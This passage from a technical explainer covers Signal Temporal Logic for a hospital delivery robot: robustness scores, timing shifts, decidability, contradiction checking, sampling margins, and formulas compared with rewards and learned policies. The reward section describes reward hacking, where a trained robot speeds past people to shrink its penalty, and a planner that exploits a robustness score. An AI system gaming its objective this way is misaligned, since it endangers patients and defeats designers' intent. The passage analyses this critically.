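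Even when the unit is fixed, the score can depend on how the engineer writes the predicate. The tests 0.5 − v ≥ 0 and 5 − 10v ≥ 0 accept the same speeds, but Donzé and Maler's definition gives the second ten times the margin. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by measuring the distance from the signal's value to the edge of the set that passes the test, but they still need a way to measure distance when the signals have different units.

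Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds, so that every predicate gives a number without units. This makes the choice of scale explicit, but someone still has to choose the bounds. If the robot's sensor has a range of 5 m and its top speed is 1.5 m/s, a speed margin of 0.1 m/s counts as much as a distance margin of 33 cm. With a 10 m sensor, it counts as much as 67 cm. Buying a longer-range sensor would therefore change how the hospital's robot is scored. Scaling has a similar effect to the weights that some versions of STL attach to rules, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

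Using a single scale for the whole formula can make the score more misleading. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must keep its speed below 50 or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute. The formula scores 45, close to the speed test's maximum of 50. Dividing by 2,100, the engine test's maximum, gives about 0.02, which looks like a narrow pass. The paper instead scales the score by the range of whichever part of the formula determines it, here the speed test, which gives 0.9.

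Another approach is to compress large margins. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) compares the tests x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 on signals that typically stay between −3 and 3. Both tests fail, but their margins differ by orders of magnitude. The paper therefore applies tanh to each margin, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. This makes the two failures nearly equal, but it also gives nearly the same value to a person 5 m away and one 10 m away.

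### What the minimum and maximum ignore

One bad instant can determine the score of a whole run. A robot that breaks the immediate rule by 0.1 for one second in an eight-hour shift gets the same score as one that breaks it by 0.1 for the whole shift. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta call this locality in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). They also describe masking, where good behaviour on other parts of the formula adds nothing to the score.

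Masking affects "or" as well as "and". At second 3 of the corridor trace, the distance margin is −0.1 and the speed margin is −0.2. If the robot slowed from 0.7 to 0.6 m/s at that second, the speed margin would improve to −0.1, but the score would not change.

A robot that kept going at 1 m/s throughout, with the same distances, would score −0.3 on the immediate rule because the nurse comes within 1.2 m. It would get the same score at 3 m/s. Robustness therefore separates this robot from the one in the trace, which scored −0.1, but doesn't reflect how fast this robot was moving. It measures the smallest change that would have brought the run up to the rule's limits, which here is placing the nurse 30 cm further away. A hospital that wants to know how dangerous a violation was should also look at the highest speed recorded while a person was near.

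Masking is a practical problem because many planning and learning programs search for the motion with the highest robustness. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call it the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. If several requirements are equally far from being met, improving one leaves the robustness unchanged, so a learning program gets no signal that the change helped.

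### Smooth scores

Minimum and maximum also have sharp corners where one term takes over from another, which causes trouble for programs that improve a motion by following the slope of the score. A common remedy is to replace them with smooth functions. For m values a₁ to aₘ, these are:

smooth min = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

smooth max = (1/k) ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

Every value contributes a little to a smooth minimum or maximum, and a larger k brings the result closer to the true one. According to *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), the smooth minimum of m values never exceeds the true minimum and is at most ln(m)/k below it.

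The delayed rule has the values 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 at seconds 0 to 4, with a minimum of 0.1. With k = 10, the smooth minimum is 0.03, which has the right sign. With k = 4, it is −0.10, although the robot obeyed the rule. The error bound implies that k must exceed about 16 to guarantee the right sign for a margin of 0.1 over five values. For the same margin over an eight-hour shift with one reading a second, k must exceed about 103, which makes the corners almost as sharp as they were before smoothing.

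The smooth maximum's error is more dangerous because it can give a positive score to a motion that breaks the rule. At second 3, the immediate rule has a distance margin of −0.1 and a speed margin of −0.2, so both tests fail, yet with k = 4 the smooth maximum is +0.03. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) corrects this by subtracting ln(2)/k, the most by which a smooth maximum of two values can exceed the true maximum, which gives −0.15 here. A positive score then guarantees satisfaction again, provided that "not" is applied only to predicates, because changing the sign of an underestimate turns it into an overestimate. However, the correction also gives some motions that obey the rule a negative score.

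*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) distinguishes soundness, where a positive score implies satisfaction, from reverse-soundness, where a negative score implies violation. Plain smoothing has both properties only in the limit as k goes to infinity. In deep learning, engineers commonly change k during training so that the approximation is more accurate towards the end, as *STLCG++* (2025) describes. Calculating the exact score for a finished motion takes little computation, so engineers can use the smooth version for the search and the exact one to check whether the resulting motion satisfies the formula.

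### Averaged scores

Averaging deals with masking more directly. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. If the margins η₁ to η_N over the window of an "always" are all positive, the score is a geometric mean:

((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + η_N))^(1/N) − 1

If any margin is zero or negative, the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by N. "And" works in the same way, and "or" and "eventually" mirror it. The sign remains sound. Here are six invented runs of four seconds each:

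| Margins | Minimum | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| −0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| −0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.10 |

The first two runs have the same minimum, but averaging gives the second a higher score for its three good seconds. Averaging also distinguishes one mild violation from four. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that the new score gives a better margin against disturbances. That may hold for the motions that a planner finds by maximising the score, but the score itself no longer guarantees a margin. The third run scores 0.36 even though its first margin is only 0.001. If that margin slipped to −0.001, the run would break the rule and its score would fall to almost zero.

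In the last two rows, one serious violation scores the same as four mild ones, which is another drawback of averaging. The longer the window, the more the average dilutes a serious violation. Averaging also changes what "eventually" rewards. F[0,300] pharmacy requires the robot to be at the pharmacy for at least one instant, but the averaged score rises the longer it stays there. A planner that maximises this score would keep the robot at the pharmacy while other wards wait.

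Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no score for "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere, and idempotent, which means that combining a value with itself returns the same value. Consider two requirements with margins close to zero. When the second margin is positive, soundness requires the combined score to change sign with the first margin, so the score is zero whenever the first margin is zero. Raising only the second margin from zero therefore has no effect, and by symmetry neither does raising only the first. If the function is smooth, raising both by a tiny amount ε then has no effect to first order, but idempotence requires the score to rise by exactly ε. The ordinary minimum is not smooth, and plain smoothing loses soundness and idempotence. Varnai and Dimarogonas kept soundness and accepted a score that is not smooth where two requirements tie for the lowest margin.

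### Shifts in time

All these scores measure changes in the signals' values, not in their timing. Suppose two robots must reach the pharmacy within 300 seconds, and both park 2 m inside. One passes through the doorway after 100 seconds. The other passes through after 290 seconds at a steady 0.2 m/s, so it is 2 m inside at 300 seconds. Both score 2, but a delay of more than 10 seconds would make the second robot miss the deadline.

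Donzé and Maler therefore defined time robustness. For a predicate at time t, it is how long the predicate has had its current truth value (the backward version) or will keep it (the forward version), with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The clauses for "not", "and" and the temporal operators stay the same. At second 300, the first robot has been in the pharmacy for 200 seconds and the second for 10. The formula still holds if all events happen later by less than the backward value, or earlier by less than the forward value.

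Neither version covers a case where some events come early and others late, as *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) points out. The delayed rule illustrates the problem. Suppose the robot's distance sensor and speed sensor have separate delays:

- If the speed readings move one second later, the robot is first slow at second 5, which is still within two seconds of the nurse coming near at second 3.
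- If the distance readings move one second earlier, the nurse is near from second 2 and the robot is slow at second 4, so the trace still passes.
- If both happen, the nurse is near at second 2 and the robot is not slow until second 5, so the trace violates the rule.

*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, which move all signals by the same amount, from asynchronous shifts, which can move each signal by a different amount. The synchronous measure is easier to compute but only gives an upper bound on the asynchronous one. In the corridor, moving both signals together by a second does not change the verdict, provided the nurse was far away before the log began. An engineer who tested only synchronous shifts would miss the failure in the third case.

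### Joint shifts in space and time

Real disturbances affect values and timing together. The second robot at the pharmacy can tolerate a position error of 2 m or a delay of 10 seconds, but not both, so quoting the two maximums as a pair would overstate what it can withstand. After a delay of 10 seconds, it has only just reached the doorway at the deadline, and any position error could put it outside. It can tolerate 1 m together with 5 seconds, or 1.6 m together with 2 seconds.

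*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines robustness as the whole set of trade-offs between tolerance to errors in the signals' values and tolerance to shifts in time. A pair (ΔX, ΔT) is admissible if the formula holds under every combination of value errors up to ΔX and time shifts up to ΔT in either direction, where each signal may shift separately. The set contains the admissible pairs in which neither number can increase without the other decreasing, known as the Pareto front.

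Donzé and Maler had already assigned a time robustness to each level of space robustness and called the result "a kind of Pareto curve". Schön and Lindemann undersell this work when they describe earlier combined measures as giving only a single number. But their own definition covers both kinds of disturbance at once, whereas Donzé and Maler proved their guarantees for each kind separately.

The exact set is hard to compute for most formulas, so Schön and Lindemann calculate a front for each predicate and combine the fronts following the formula's structure. "And" keeps the pairs that both parts can tolerate, and "or" keeps the best pairs from either part. They proved that the result never overestimates what the trace can withstand, though it may underestimate it. A trace that violates the formula gets an empty set, so this measure, unlike ordinary robustness, does not show how badly a robot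 broke a rule.

Schön and Lindemann tried the method on a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet. The jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threatened corridor by a deadline, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within a set period. The climb limited how much position error the flight could tolerate for time shifts of fewer than 30 steps, while the corridor deadline set the limit for shifts of 30 or more. An engineer who looked only at ordinary robustness would have seen the climb as the weak point and overlooked the deadline. The calculation took about 70 seconds, mostly for the no-fly zone.

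Their other test used a recorded scene from the Waymo Open Dataset, in which a vehicle passes a crossing just before a pedestrian steps into the road. The two had to stay at least 1 m apart. The tolerable position error fell almost in a straight line as the time shift grew, but the slope did not match the relative speed of the vehicle and the pedestrian, though one might have expected it to. When Schön and Lindemann held the pedestrian's position fixed on the pavement, the line became a curve. Each calculation took less than a second.

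One flight and one street scene show that the method can identify which requirement would fail first, but they don't show how often this would change an engineer's decision. The method also covers only shifts in time. A delivery robot with a weak battery falls further behind the longer it drives, which stretches its schedule instead of shifting it, so a tolerance of five seconds at the pharmacy doesn't show how much battery power the robot can lose and still meet its specification.

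## What the logic cannot express or decide

Plain STL handles some requirements badly or not at all, such as a limit on the total time that the robot spends near people, or a condition that only has to hold with 99% probability. Researchers have extended the language for these cases, but each extension either makes formulas harder to check or needs information that a trace doesn't contain. Even without extensions, no program can determine for every formula whether there is a trace that satisfies it.

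### Total time

The usual operators don't add up time. Suppose the hospital allows the robot at most ten minutes near people in any hour. "Always" could ban the robot from being near anyone, and "eventually" could require it to be away at some instant, but neither can limit the total time it spends near people.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator C for this purpose. It requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window. Because it sets a minimum, the hospital has to turn its rule round and require the robot to be away from people for at least 50 minutes in every hour. With one reading a second, the formula is:

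G C[0,3599]^3000 (d ≥ 1.5)

STL can express such requirements when readings are evenly spaced, as they are in Chen and colleagues' setting, although they say it cannot. A formula could list every set of 3,000 readings at which the robot might be away and join them with "or". The list would have more than 10^700 entries, so the operator is still useful. In continuous time, a window contains infinitely many instants, so nobody could write such a list.

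If the new operator requires a condition to hold for at least k readings, its robustness is the kth-highest margin. In the corridor trace, "slow for at least two of the seven readings" scores 0.1, the second-highest speed margin, and "at least three" scores −0.2. The score is still in metres or metres per second, so it doesn't measure how many minutes a robot went over its allowance. A robot that stayed 1.49 m from somebody all day would score only −0.01.

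Monitoring also takes more work, because the program must keep the values in each window sorted. Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 simulated one-minute runs of an electricity grid, with limits on the total time at high voltage. The monitor needed about 200 seconds of computation, compared with 58,600 for a simpler method that recalculated everything. Stopping runs early also cut simulation time from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds. They leave open how to check whether formulas with the new operator contradict each other.

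### Probabilities

A hospital may require that, with at least 99% probability, the robot stay at least half a metre from everyone for the next ten seconds. A single trace can't show whether the robot meets this requirement, because the probability is defined over many possible runs.

Papers on Probabilistic STL put the probability in different places. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) attaches a confidence level to each predicate. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, can attach it to a whole formula:

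P≥0.99 [G[0,10](d ≥ 0.5)]

If the robot keeps its distance with 99% probability at each of ten readings, and the readings are independent, the probability that it keeps its distance at all ten is only about 90%. A ward manager who sees "99%" therefore needs to know which part of the formula it applies to.

To estimate the probability, the *SENTIL* program needs earlier sensor readings with known true values. It fits a model of the sensor's errors, generates many traces that could have produced the current readings, and counts how many satisfy the formula. It needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) traces to be within ε of the right probability with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 18,445 traces for an error of one percentage point and about 1.8 million for a tenth of a percentage point.

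Rare failures need a different method, which copies the simulated runs that come closest to failing and discards the others. For a collision scenario with a failure probability of one in ten million, Quansah and Bonnah report that this method took 8.3 seconds on a graphics processor, while ordinary sampling took 4,200 seconds on a conventional processor.

These calculations assume that the model is right. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow the real world to differ from the simulator, up to a limit on the statistical distance between the two. They acknowledge that engineers often don't know this distance exactly, so the 99% may depend on an unmeasured value.

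### Comparisons between runs

Suppose the robot sometimes collects opioids, and the hospital doesn't want an onlooker to realise that it is heading for the drug store until it is almost there. Whether the destination stays hidden during a run depends on where else the robot could have gone from the same position. A requirement like this, which applies to a set of runs, is called a hyperproperty. HyperSTL can express it by putting "there is a run" or "for every run" in front of a formula whose predicates may compare runs.

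Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties*, planned such a path for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot collects packages and takes them to one of three destinations, one of which is secret. Their formula requires a second run that also completes the task. Both runs must be in the same state two seconds before the robot reaches the secret destination, and the second must then stay away from that destination. The planner found a path from which the robot could still have turned towards another destination. In another example, a drone must be able to predict where the robot is going, so every run that completes the task from the same state must reach the same place.

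To keep the destination secret, the planner must plan for two copies of the robot at once. Making the robot predictable is harder, because the planner must rule out every alternative. It computes a candidate path, searches for a run that breaks the requirement, adds that run to a list and plans again. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" in the requirement adds another loop inside the previous one. If the robot has infinitely many possible control inputs, the engineer has to limit the number of rounds, and the planner may then stop without an answer.

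*On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) describes a general checker for HyperSTL as very difficult to build. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) replaces "there is" and "for every" with probabilities over runs, so a program can work from sampled runs.

### Many robots

A hospital with 20 robots might require each of them always to have radio contact with at least two others whose batteries are more than half full. Plain STL can state this rule for a fixed fleet, although Zhao, Zhu and colleagues write that STL "lacks the ability to specify spatial agent interactions". A predicate can use any function of the signals, including the quality of the radio link between robots 3 and 7. But the formula is long, because it has to list 171 pairs of other robots for each robot, or 3,420 in all, and the hospital has to rewrite it whenever it buys another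 robot.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, shorten such rules with operators that count. They represent the robots as points in a graph, with a link wherever one robot can, for example, hear or see another. The operator "In" counts the links that arrive from robots meeting some condition, and "Out" counts the links to such robots. In simplified notation, the rule for every robot becomes:

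G In[radio, at least 2](battery > 50%)

An STL-GO monitor needs the graph at every instant, which a log of distances and speeds doesn't contain. STL-GO originally gave only true-or-false verdicts. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) has since added numerical scores, and *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (2026) uses STL-GO formulas to plan motion.

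### Undecidable questions

A monitor only has to check whether one trace satisfies a formula. It is harder to decide whether at least one satisfying trace exists (satisfiability) or whether every possible run of a given robot satisfies the formula (verification). Tumova and colleagues say that verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for STL because its signals are continuous. Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer in finite time for every input, though one may still succeed on many inputs.

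*Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) attributes the undecidability of satisfiability to exact response times, like those that Alur and colleagues ruled out. For example, a formula could require every blink of a lamp to be followed by another exactly one second later, and every blink after the first second to be preceded by one exactly one second earlier. Each second would then repeat the pattern of the last. Continuous time sets no limit on the number of blinks in a second, so the pattern could store any amount of data.

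With a few more rules, one second's pattern can represent a computer's memory, and the next second's pattern can represent that memory one step later. An engineer could then write a formula that some trace satisfies only if a given program eventually stops. A method that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. If the response may come anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds later, blinks can drift and merge, and the copying becomes unreliable.

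Several restrictions make satisfiability decidable again:

- One is to ban single-instant windows, as Metric Interval Temporal Logic does.
- Another approach allows exact windows but requires every window to have an end, so the copying cannot go on for ever.
- A third measures time in whole steps, which limits how much can happen in a second.

*The Unary Fragments of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2013) reports that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete under either of the first two restrictions, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) reports the same when time advances in whole steps. Some smaller languages without "until" are easier to check. The STL grammar given earlier allows both single-instant windows and operators with no time limit, and this combination makes the problem undecidable when time is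 continuous.

These restrictions apply only to the formula, but verification also involves the robot. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out that verification is undecidable for general models of machines that combine software with physical motion. An engineer who wants a definite answer may therefore have to simplify the model of the robot as well.

### Finding contradictory requirements

A hospital with thirty rules needs to know whether any motion could obey all of them. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote a program that answers this for whole time steps and windows that end. They show with two rules from a railway system how hard a contradiction can be to spot. Here are the same rules adapted to the robot, with times in minutes:

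G[3,50] F[5,20] pharmacy

G[10,60](pharmacy → G[20,40] ¬pharmacy)

The first rule requires regular visits to the pharmacy. The second bars the robot from the pharmacy between 20 and 40 minutes after each visit, perhaps so that staff can restock. The robot cannot satisfy both rules. The first rule, evaluated at minute 5, requires a visit at some minute s between 10 and 25. The second rule then bars the robot from the pharmacy from s + 20 to s + 40. But the first rule, evaluated at s + 15, requires a visit between s + 20 and s + 35, which falls entirely within the barred period.

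The program looks for such contradictions by building a tree, called a tableau. Each node contains a time and the requirements that remain. The program repeats three steps:

1. It splits each requirement into what must hold now and what can wait. "Always" needs its condition now and for the rest of its window. "Eventually" creates two branches, one where the condition holds now and one where it has to hold later. "Or" creates a branch for each alternative.
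2. It asks a solver whether the conditions on the signals at this time are compatible. It rejects a branch if they clash, or if an "eventually" has reached the end of its window without being met. It accepts a branch if no temporal requirements remain.
3. On any other branch, it moves to the next time step, or jumps ahead to the next time when a window opens or closes if nothing new can happen before then.

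An accepted branch gives a trace that obeys all the rules. If the program rejects every branch, the rules contradict each other. Melani and colleagues proved that the program always finishes and gives the right answer.

An example is G[0,10](v ≤ 0.5) ∧ F[0,11](v ≥ 1.5), with times in seconds and speeds in m/s. At time 0, the branch where the robot is already moving at 1.5 m/s or more contradicts the speed limit. The other branch jumps to second 10, where the same contradiction occurs, and then moves to second 11. The limit has ended by then, so the program accepts the branch. But a robot that needs two seconds to gain 1 m/s couldn't go from 0.5 m/s at second 10 to 1.5 m/s at second 11. The program checks only whether the rules are compatible with each other, not whether the robot can accelerate fast enough to follow them.

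Melani and colleagues compared the program with a method that creates separate variables for every time step and gives them all to a general solver. These are five of the nine sets of requirements whose times they list:

| Requirements | Number | Time steps covered | Tableau (s) | Other method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 4 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Powertrain | 9 | 1,250 | 1.2 | 19.1 |
| Transmission and fuel control | 10 | 2,020 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
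| Industrial aerospace project | 31 | 1,010 | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| Satellite attitude control | 37 | 13,799 | 1.9 | stopped at 120 |

The tableau was slower only on the railway rules. The railway rules, the transmission set and the satellite set were all contradictory. All three were adapted from earlier papers, so the contradictions may not have been in the original requirements. The aerospace set, which came from a real system, was consistent.

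Jumping was essential for long windows. Without it, the powertrain set took 93 seconds and the satellite set did not finish within two minutes. In a separate test on 63 sets of true-or-false requirements from NASA and Boeing projects, the tableau was about as fast as an earlier method, though the earlier method solved a few more sets. The tableau was much faster than that method on thousands of randomly generated formulas, many with long windows.

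### What can happen between readings

The tableau represents time only in whole steps. Melani and colleagues argue that this suits digital controllers, which also work in steps, but people in a corridor move continuously. Checking a sampled trace therefore requires a safety margin, whose size depends on how fast the distance between the robot and a person can change.

Let the distance change by at most L metres per second, and let two successive readings, d₀ and d₁, be T seconds apart. At a time s after the first reading, the distance is at least d₀ − Ls. It is also at least d₁ − L(T − s), because it has only T − s seconds left to reach d₁. The real distance can't be below the average of these two limits, so:

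d ≥ (d₀ + d₁)/2 − LT/2

If the readings are equal, the distance can dip as much as LT/2 below them. If they differ, it can't dip as far below the lower one.

Suppose the robot and a person can approach each other at 2.5 m/s. With one reading a second, LT/2 is 1.25 m, so the distance could fall to 0.75 m halfway between two readings of 2 m. In the corridor trace, the nurse is 1.4 m away at second 3 and 1.2 m away at second 4, but could have been only 5 cm from the robot between those readings. With ten readings a second, LT/2 falls to 0.125 m.

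To be sure that the distance never fell below 1.5 m, a check of a finished recording should therefore require every reading to be at least 1.5 + LT/2. This is 2.75 m with one reading a second and 1.625 m with ten. A robot that is still driving needs twice that margin, LT, because the distance could fall by that much before the next reading arrives.

Speed needs a margin too. If the robot's speed can change by at most 1 m/s in a second and is read once a second, it can rise by 0.5 m/s and fall back between readings. The readings can therefore prove that the robot never exceeded 0.5 m/s only if it was stationary at every one. An "eventually" requirement needs no such margin, because one reading of 0.5 m/s or less inside the window is enough to show that the robot slowed down.

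A similar margin works for longer formulas. Joining the readings with straight lines gives a trace that is never more than LT/2 from the real signal, where L is now the fastest rate of change of any signal. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* proved that, for predicates like the delivery robot's, the robustness can't change by more than the signals do. So if the trace's robustness is more than LT/2, the real motion satisfies the formula.

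The program has to evaluate the joined-up trace at every instant, though, because a window can open or close between readings. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) studies when checking only the readings is enough, but its main results exclude formulas with nested temporal operators, such as the delayed slowing rule. Some control methods avoid the problem by guaranteeing that the formula also holds between readings.

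Taking readings more often shrinks the margin but lengthens the trace. At ten readings a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 time steps, about twenty times as many as the satellite requirements cover.

The value of L, which doesn't appear in the formula, also depends on an assumption about how fast people move. If somebody runs towards the robot at 4 m/s while it drives at 1 m/s, L doubles to 5 and the margin doubles too. The bound applies to the real distance, which may differ from the distance the robot's sensor measures. When a nurse steps out of a side room, the measured distance can drop from 4 m to 1.4 m between two readings, however close together they are, because the wall had blocked the sensor's view.

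## Which design decisions a formula states and which it leaves out

The assumed speed of people in the corridor affects how the robot drives, but nobody can find it by reading the formula. Other decisions are there to read. The slowing rule with a three-second hold contains several:

G(d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5))

The rule specifies what to measure, how near is too near, what triggers the rule, how long the robot may take to slow down and how long it must stay slow. It also counts everybody as a person and allows no exceptions, although neither decision has its own symbol.

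### Seven decisions in one rule

Each formula in the table changes one decision and keeps the others. It would go inside the same "always".

| Decision | Rival formula | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity: distance in any direction | d_ahead ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Nurse awaiting a delivery | Patient walking beside the robot |
| Threshold: 1.5 m | d ≥ 2.5 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Patient who is unsteady | Nurse awaiting a delivery |
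| Trigger: a person is near | not on the ward or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Patient whom the sensor misses | Nurse awaiting a delivery at night |
| Grace period: 1 s | d ≥ 1.5 or G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Patient stepping out of a room | Hospital, which gets slower deliveries |
| Duration: 3 s | d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1] G[0,10](v ≤ 0.5) | Patient who moves away slowly | Nurse awaiting a delivery |
| Who counts: everybody | d_patient ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Nurse awaiting a delivery | Staff and visitors in the corridor |
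| Exceptions: none | d ≥ 1.5 or urgent or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5) | Patient who needs the medicine | Everybody else in the corridor |

Some of these trade-offs are easy to estimate. Suppose the robot normally drives at 1.2 m/s and passes close to 20 people standing along its route. With a threshold of 1.5 m, it slows to a crawl for about 3 m per person and loses 3.5 seconds each time, for a total of 70 seconds. With a threshold of 2.5 m, it loses nearly two minutes. These estimates ignore braking and the three-second hold. Giving patients the extra metre makes the nurse wait about 47 seconds longer, and a ward manager can decide whether that is worth it.

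Removing the grace period is a small change to the formula, but in a corridor lined with doors it would in effect set a new speed limit of 0.5 m/s. When a nurse steps out of a side room 1.4 m from the robot, the robot can obey the stricter rule only if it is already moving that slowly, so it would have to pass every doorway at that speed.

The ward-wide trigger needs a map and the robot's position, so it works even if the robot fails to detect anybody. The formula that protects only patients requires the robot to tell patients from visitors. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that a camera that can recognise care-home residents raises questions about their privacy. An exception for urgent deliveries requires somebody to label them, and if the wards do this themselves, they may soon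 label most deliveries urgent.

People who turn traffic rules into formulas face similar choices.

### The same aim as a reward

An engineer could pursue the same aim without a formula by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to collect as many points as possible. The engineer decides what adds or subtracts points. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second a delivery takes, and another 1.6 points for every second it moves faster than 0.5 m/s within 1.5 m of a person.

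As before, the robot travels about 3 m of corridor while passing somebody. At 0.5 m/s this takes 6 seconds and the robot loses 6 points. At 1.2 m/s it takes 2.5 seconds and the robot loses 6.5 points, so it learns to slow down. If the hospital raises the top speed to 1.5 m/s and retrains the robot, passing at top speed takes 2 seconds and loses only 5.2 points, so the robot learns to speed up. The penalty was meant to protect people, but the robot can also reduce it by spending less time near them.

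A reviewer can point to 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s in this reward, just as in the formula. But whether the robot slows down also depends on its top speed and on every other term in the reward. The reviewer can work this out on paper when there are two terms, but with a dozen they would have to train the robot to find out.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) gives this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, as a reason for using STL. A neural network first learned from random actions how a simulated machine moves. A planner then searched for the sequence of actions whose predicted motion had the highest robustness, carried out the first action and searched again. The method worked on several simulated tasks, including reaching with a robot arm, parking a car and following another car. These experiments show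 that STL can replace a reward on these tasks. They don't test whether STL prevents reward hacking, because they didn't include a reward that a program had exploited. A planner can also exploit robustness, since it is a score too, as with the averaged score that would keep a robot at the pharmacy.

The formulas in that paper also have loopholes. The parking formula requires the car to be within 0.02 units of the target in both directions at some instant. It does not constrain speed or heading, although both were among the signals, so a car that crosses the space sideways at full speed satisfies it. The formula for following another car, F G(50 > d > 15), requires the gap d between the cars to eventually stay between 15 and 50, but allows the car to come much closer before then. A reader can find both loopholes without training anything, and can close them by adding a speed condition to the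 parking formula and removing the F from the following formula.

The weights in a reward or cost function may also be hard to find. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted existing navigation software for a care robot. The software's optimisation loop contained fixed weights of −11.0 for keeping to one side when passing a person and 2.0 for progress towards the goal, so changing them meant editing the source code. Landuyt concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency. That is true only if the two terms vary over similar ranges, which nobody can tell from the weights alone.

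### The same aim as a learned policy

A learned policy is typically a neural network that turns what the robot senses directly into movements. It may contain millions of numbers, none of which represents the distance 1.5 m. A reviewer can point to the examples the policy learned from, or to a run where the robot behaved badly. They can also stand 1.4 m from the robot and see what it does, but this tests only one situation.

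Engineers can combine a learned policy with STL formulas that limit what the robot may do, as in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*. A hospital could then dispute the limits, but would learn nothing about why the robot behaves as it does within them.

Tumova and colleagues describe methods that learn an STL formula, or only its thresholds, from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. If engineers recorded how porters push trolleys and a program derived a threshold of 1.1 m, the formula would look the same as one that a safety committee had agreed on. Someone who wants to dispute the threshold needs to know where it came from, and the formula does not record that.

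### What the formula leaves out

The symbol d leaves the most design decisions unstated. The robot in Landuyt's study, a PAL TIAGo, navigates mainly with a laser scanner about 20 cm above the floor, which detects only what crosses a horizontal plane at that height. If such a scanner supplied d, the distance to a patient in a wheelchair would be measured to whichever part of the chair crosses that plane, and a leg in a plaster cast sticking out above the plane would be ignored.

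In the simulator, the scanner often missed people who were visible on the screen. A robot could drive through a simulated crowd while d stayed large and still satisfy the slowing rule. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a formula is met only because the situation it was written for never arises. Landuyt solved the problem by sending each person's exact position from the simulator to the planner, but this gives the simulated robot a more accurate d than any sensor on a ward could.

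A predicate may also depend on a neural network, since STL allows any function of the signals. For example, a formula could require the robot to slow down whenever a person detector's confidence is at least 0.8. The formula states this threshold, so a reviewer can argue for 0.7 instead, but it doesn't show whether the detector recognises somebody under a blanket, which depends on the detector's design and training images.

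Both planning and testing also rest on assumptions about how people move. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for planning the flights of a drone that brings tools to workers on power lines. It promises that the drone will meet its deadlines "as long as the human behavior allows for it". In Landuyt's simulations, people walked along fixed paths and did not step aside even when a collision was imminent. A robot that does well in these simulations may still get stuck in a doorway when a patient keeps trying to let it pass.

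Finally, a formula places no limits on behaviour it does not mention. Landuyt limited the experimental planner to 0.4 m/s, so a robot using it would always obey the slowing rule, yet in simulation it frequently came within 0.45 m of people. The slowing rule also does not distinguish between sliding sideways and turning before moving off. The TIAGo can do both, but people found the sliding hard to predict, so Landuyt made it turn first.

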